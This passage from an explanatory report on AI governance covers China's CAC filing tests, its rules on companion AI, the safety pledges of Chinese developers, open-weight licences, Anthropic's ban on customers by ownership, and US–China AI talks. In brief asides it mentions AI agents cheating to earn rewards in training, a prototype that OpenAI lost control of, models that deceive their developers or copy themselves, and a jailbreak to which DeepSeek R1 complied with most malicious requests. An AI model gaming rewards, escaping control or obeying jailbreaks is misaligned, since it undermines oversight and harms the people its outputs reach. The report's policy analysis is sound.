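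Its share price is no better as evidence of the dispute's effect on the company. The shares reached $115.10 on their first day, 19 November, but closed at $97.17. They were trading at about $88 the next morning when Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, so they had already fallen a long way before he spoke. Investors had also known about the dispute for nine months when they bought $81.3 billion of shares in the offering, which Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* describes as a record. They evidently thought Anthropic could withstand the dispute, but that does not mean they thought it had profited from it.

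## Chinese developers and the Chinese state

Chinese developers can't offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China until regulators are satisfied with its answers. No American agency has this routine power over releases, although Chinese officials use it mainly to control political content. Chinese developers therefore have much less room to refuse their government than Anthropic, which could refuse the Pentagon's terms and take the U.S. government to court.

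### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this covers almost every chatbot and image generator open to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, enforces the rules. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructed the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024:

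1. The developer files its algorithm with the central CAC, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests the model against a national standard and writes a report on the results.
3. It submits the report with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions, its rules for staff who label training data, and its user agreement.
4. It gives the CAC's provincial office test accounts, so that officials or an agency working for them can question the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the developer retrains the model and they test it again.
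5. The CAC adds the service to a public list and stays in contact with the developer after launch.

The lawyers disagreed about some details, and the procedure kept changing. The double filing was still in place in 2026, according to *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by Chinese lawyers (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). DeepSeek's chatbot was on the list by spring 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The public sees only successful filings. No developer formally fails, but one can spend a long time adjusting its model and trying again.

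Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang has described many firms as merely registering their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Sheehan's description fits public chatbots better, because a company cannot launch one without an official's acceptance.

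The 2023 rules exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public. An internal research prototype like the one OpenAI lost control of in July 2026 would therefore not have required a filing in China either.

### What the tests measure

The current standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others include breaches of copyright and privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

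| What the developer checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions that could bring out any of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |
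| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |

A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass the first test. The questions a model should answer in the third test include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused to discuss China would fail.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, reports that provincial officials often expect higher scores than it specifies. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare at least 5,000 questions and show a refusal rate of 97 per cent. Developers normally run the standard's tests themselves, and some may conceal unsuitable training data, which is one reason for officials to run their own.

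None of the 31 risks specifically covers a model that deceives its developer, copies itself or helps someone make a biological weapon. A February 2024 technical document included an instruction for developers to watch for such dangers, but the national standard dropped it. A model could therefore pass every test in the table and still be very good at breaking into computers.

Officials have begun to pay more attention to these risks. In September 2026, AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reported that China's AI regulator had pointed to the dangers of losing control of AI and of using it in biology. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that the authorities were still concentrating on information security and content.

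### The July 2026 rules on human-like AI

On 15 July 2026 China began to regulate AI services, such as virtual companions, that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules exclude customer service bots and work assistants. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the duties the rules impose.

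A provider must assess its service before launch and send the report to the provincial CAC. It must do so again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, when new technology changes the service significantly, or when a risk to national security or the public interest appears. The assessment covers matters such as how the provider recognises a user in crisis and protects children and elderly people. Provincial officials review the reports each year, and they can order a new assessment and inspect the premises of a provider that has failed to do one.

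Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. They must remind users every two hours how long they have been talking, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life seems to be in danger. The final text strengthened the protection of children, but AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the text dropped duties in the draft that companies would have found hard to carry out at scale.

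The largest fine specific to these rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a trivial sum for a big company. By comparison, the EU can fine a frontier developer 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. China's stronger threat is that officials can order a provider to shut down its service. App stores must also check that a companion app has completed its assessment before they list it.

### What obedience reveals about a developer

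An audit separates safe developers from unsafe ones only if the unsafe ones would decline it. Chinese companies must complete the CAC's procedure to offer a chatbot to the public in China, so careful and careless companies both go through it. Completing the filing shows that a company wants Chinese users and can control its model's answers well enough to satisfy officials. It shows almost nothing about what the company would do without the requirement, just as obeying European law shows almost nothing about what an American company would do voluntarily.

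The choices that the law leaves to a company are more informative. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may focus on business customers or launch abroad first to avoid the procedure or the wait. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the national standard, while Zhipu, Moonshot and Xiaomi were not listed as drafters. But a company may help write a rule either to improve safety or to make compliance easier. In 2024 Alibaba argued for lighter control of training data and more control of outputs, which would have saved it work but might also have been the better way to prevent harm.

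The Asia Society found that China's leading developers generally treat safety more as a legal obligation than as a research priority. Several people it spoke to said American chip restrictions left companies with too little computing power for safety tests. This is probably partly true, since tests and training compete for the same chips, but the companies also want the restrictions lifted.

### What Chinese developers have promised voluntarily

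In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses and be more open about their safety work. The alliance operates under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute attached to the industry ministry. The commitments are legally voluntary, but refusing a request from such a body could be awkward for a company that needs the government's goodwill.

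Signing was evidently optional, though. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing when companies renewed and slightly expanded the commitments in July 2025. The absence of a leading developer makes the other signatures a little more informative. Thirteen companies have also signed separate commitments on AI agents, according to AI Safety in China.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu joined Western developers in promising to publish a safety framework with limits on the risks it would accept. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that compliance among the other signatories was patchy.

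Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the most developed Chinese framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines", which call for stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which call for a halt. The laboratory also tested leading Chinese and foreign models and found that none crossed a red line, though most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The framework addresses dangers missing from the CAC's tests, but private developers don't have to adopt it.

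Developers can also volunteer for outside tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for its assessments. But the institute's public results have become less useful. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests of whether models sought power, but by early 2025 the published update covered only hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

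DeepSeek accepted a different form of scrutiny when it submitted its paper on the R1 model to *Nature*, which published it in September 2025. Independent reviewers questioned the company's methods, and DeepSeek added information about safety. The reviewers had far less access to DeepSeek than METR had to Anthropic's staff and internal tools.

In autumn 2026, AI Safety in China reported several further steps. Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot restricted the use of its Kimi models for offensive hacking, and DeepSeek worked on preventing agents from cheating to earn rewards in training. These steps are better evidence of a company's intentions than a compulsory filing, unless the state privately asked for them. It may have done so in Zhipu's case. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance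 that summer to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their best models.

The clearest evidence of limits Alibaba has accepted is a 2024 white paper on how it controls the content of its models' answers, though those controls overlap heavily with what the CAC already requires. It is unclear whether Xiaomi, a phone maker that also develops AI models, has accepted any comparable limits beyond its legal duties.

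### Open weights and their licences

Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Scientific American reported that the company still planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, so that others could run and modify it. Publishing weights allows much wider use than a developer's own computing capacity can support, but Moonshot can enforce its limits on hacking only on its own service. Lawfare cites research from May 2026 showing that users can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and easily.

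Chinese developers seldom use their licences to replace this lost control. Zhipu promised to publish GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to Kira Nolan in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*. This standard software licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright notice.

Moonshot published Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, in 2025 under the same licence with one extra condition. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". This condition gives Moonshot publicity but doesn't restrict anyone's use of the model. A hospital and a weapons maker would have the same rights under either licence. Moonshot's terms for K3 may be different.

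DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for its V3 model prohibited military use and the exploitation of children, among other things. A month later, the company released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions. It gave up little practical control, because it would rarely have discovered a violation and would have had almost no chance of successfully suing a foreign army.

Defenders of open weights answer that publishing them lets anyone inspect a model without the developer's permission. In September 2025 CAISI reported on DeepSeek models it had downloaded. When testers used a common jailbreak, the newer version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. DeepSeek had no contract with the testers and no right to redact the report, so it couldn't delay or soften the result. In 2026 American and British evaluators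 jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it roughly equal to the best American models of about six months earlier, according to Lawfare.

Publishing weights makes independent evaluation much easier, because testers can work without the developer's invitation, which METR needs. But it doesn't provide an audit. The weights don't contain the company's incident records or its unreleased models, or show whether managers ignored a warning. Outsiders also get the weights only at release, when it is too late for a discovery to keep the model from attackers.

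Beijing may now be reconsidering unrestricted publication. The most restrictive option discussed at the Commerce Ministry was barring public release, and in October 2026 the government announced draft export controls on AI. AI Safety in China concluded that the draft controls would not end open-weight releases. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts that officials may instead apply different rules to models according to their risk.

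### Limits by nationality

American developers already decide who may use their models partly by nationality. Anthropic had long refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any organisation controlled from a country where it doesn't sell, including any more than half owned by companies based there. A Singapore firm 51 per cent owned by Alibaba therefore can't use Claude, wherever its staff work.

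Anthropic gave two main reasons for the ban. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, even when they operate abroad. Chinese companies could also use Claude to help their country's military or to build competing models through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. The second reason is partly commercial, so the ban is less purely a sacrifice for safety than Anthropic suggested.

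It cost Anthropic money. An executive at the company told the Financial Times at the time that the loss would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". For scale, $200 million would have been about 4 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue run rate that August. Anthropic also lost at least one researcher, Yao Shunyu, partly over its attitude to China. Yao, who moved to Google DeepMind, wrote that he strongly disagreed with Anthropic's description of China as an adversarial nation.

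OpenAI's restrictions are based mainly on the customer's location. Mainland China and Hong Kong are not on its list of supported places, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from them, which it described as enforcing the existing list. Microsoft continued to sell some customers in China access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, so the effect of the block depended partly on which company a customer bought from. It is unclear how much revenue OpenAI gave up.

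Critics object that an ownership rule punishes companies for their nationality without evidence of wrongdoing. It also helps Chinese competitors. Zhipu responded to Anthropic's ban almost immediately by offering Claude users free credit to switch to its models. The ban is easiest to enforce against companies that are honest about who owns them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. If the accusation is true, the ban failed to stop some of the companies it was most meant to stop. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that American AI companies now want Washington to act against distillation.

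As with other usage policies, the developer can lift these limits at any time. They show that it is willing to lose sales but give the public no information about how safely it tests its models.

### The US–China dialogue

At their summit in late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reported that the White House had not specified when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

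Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue in November as already established. He said the two countries also expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This could be useful if, for example, Chinese officials learned how CAISI tests for hacking ability and began testing for it themselves. But a government can explain its methods without letting anyone see a model, a test result or a company's records. Nothing announced so far gives either country a right to inspect the other's developers.

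Even the warning channel needs domestic rules that don't fully exist. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. OpenAI told Australia, an American ally, about the Medicare breach four weeks after recording it. It is also unclear who would run the channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, and that responsibility in China is also split among many bodies.

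Before an earlier summit, McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* predicted that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith and recommended narrow talks backed by maximum pressure on chip exports. After the September summit, McGuire thought its limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, though he accepted that talking could help both governments understand the risks. Some Chinese experts want closer cooperation. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a national working group on AI safety standards, called in March 2026 for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results.

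Such recognition would require each side to trust or check tests it hadn't run. Brundage and colleagues judged that checks strong enough for a US–China agreement were not feasible at the start of 2026. Access is also unequal. American evaluators can download Kimi K3 and test it without permission, but Chinese evaluators can't download Claude or GPT-6. Anthropic's ownership rule also keeps Chinese-controlled organisations from using Claude even as ordinary customers. For inspection to be mutual, American developers would have to give Chinese evaluators access that they now deny to Chinese customers.
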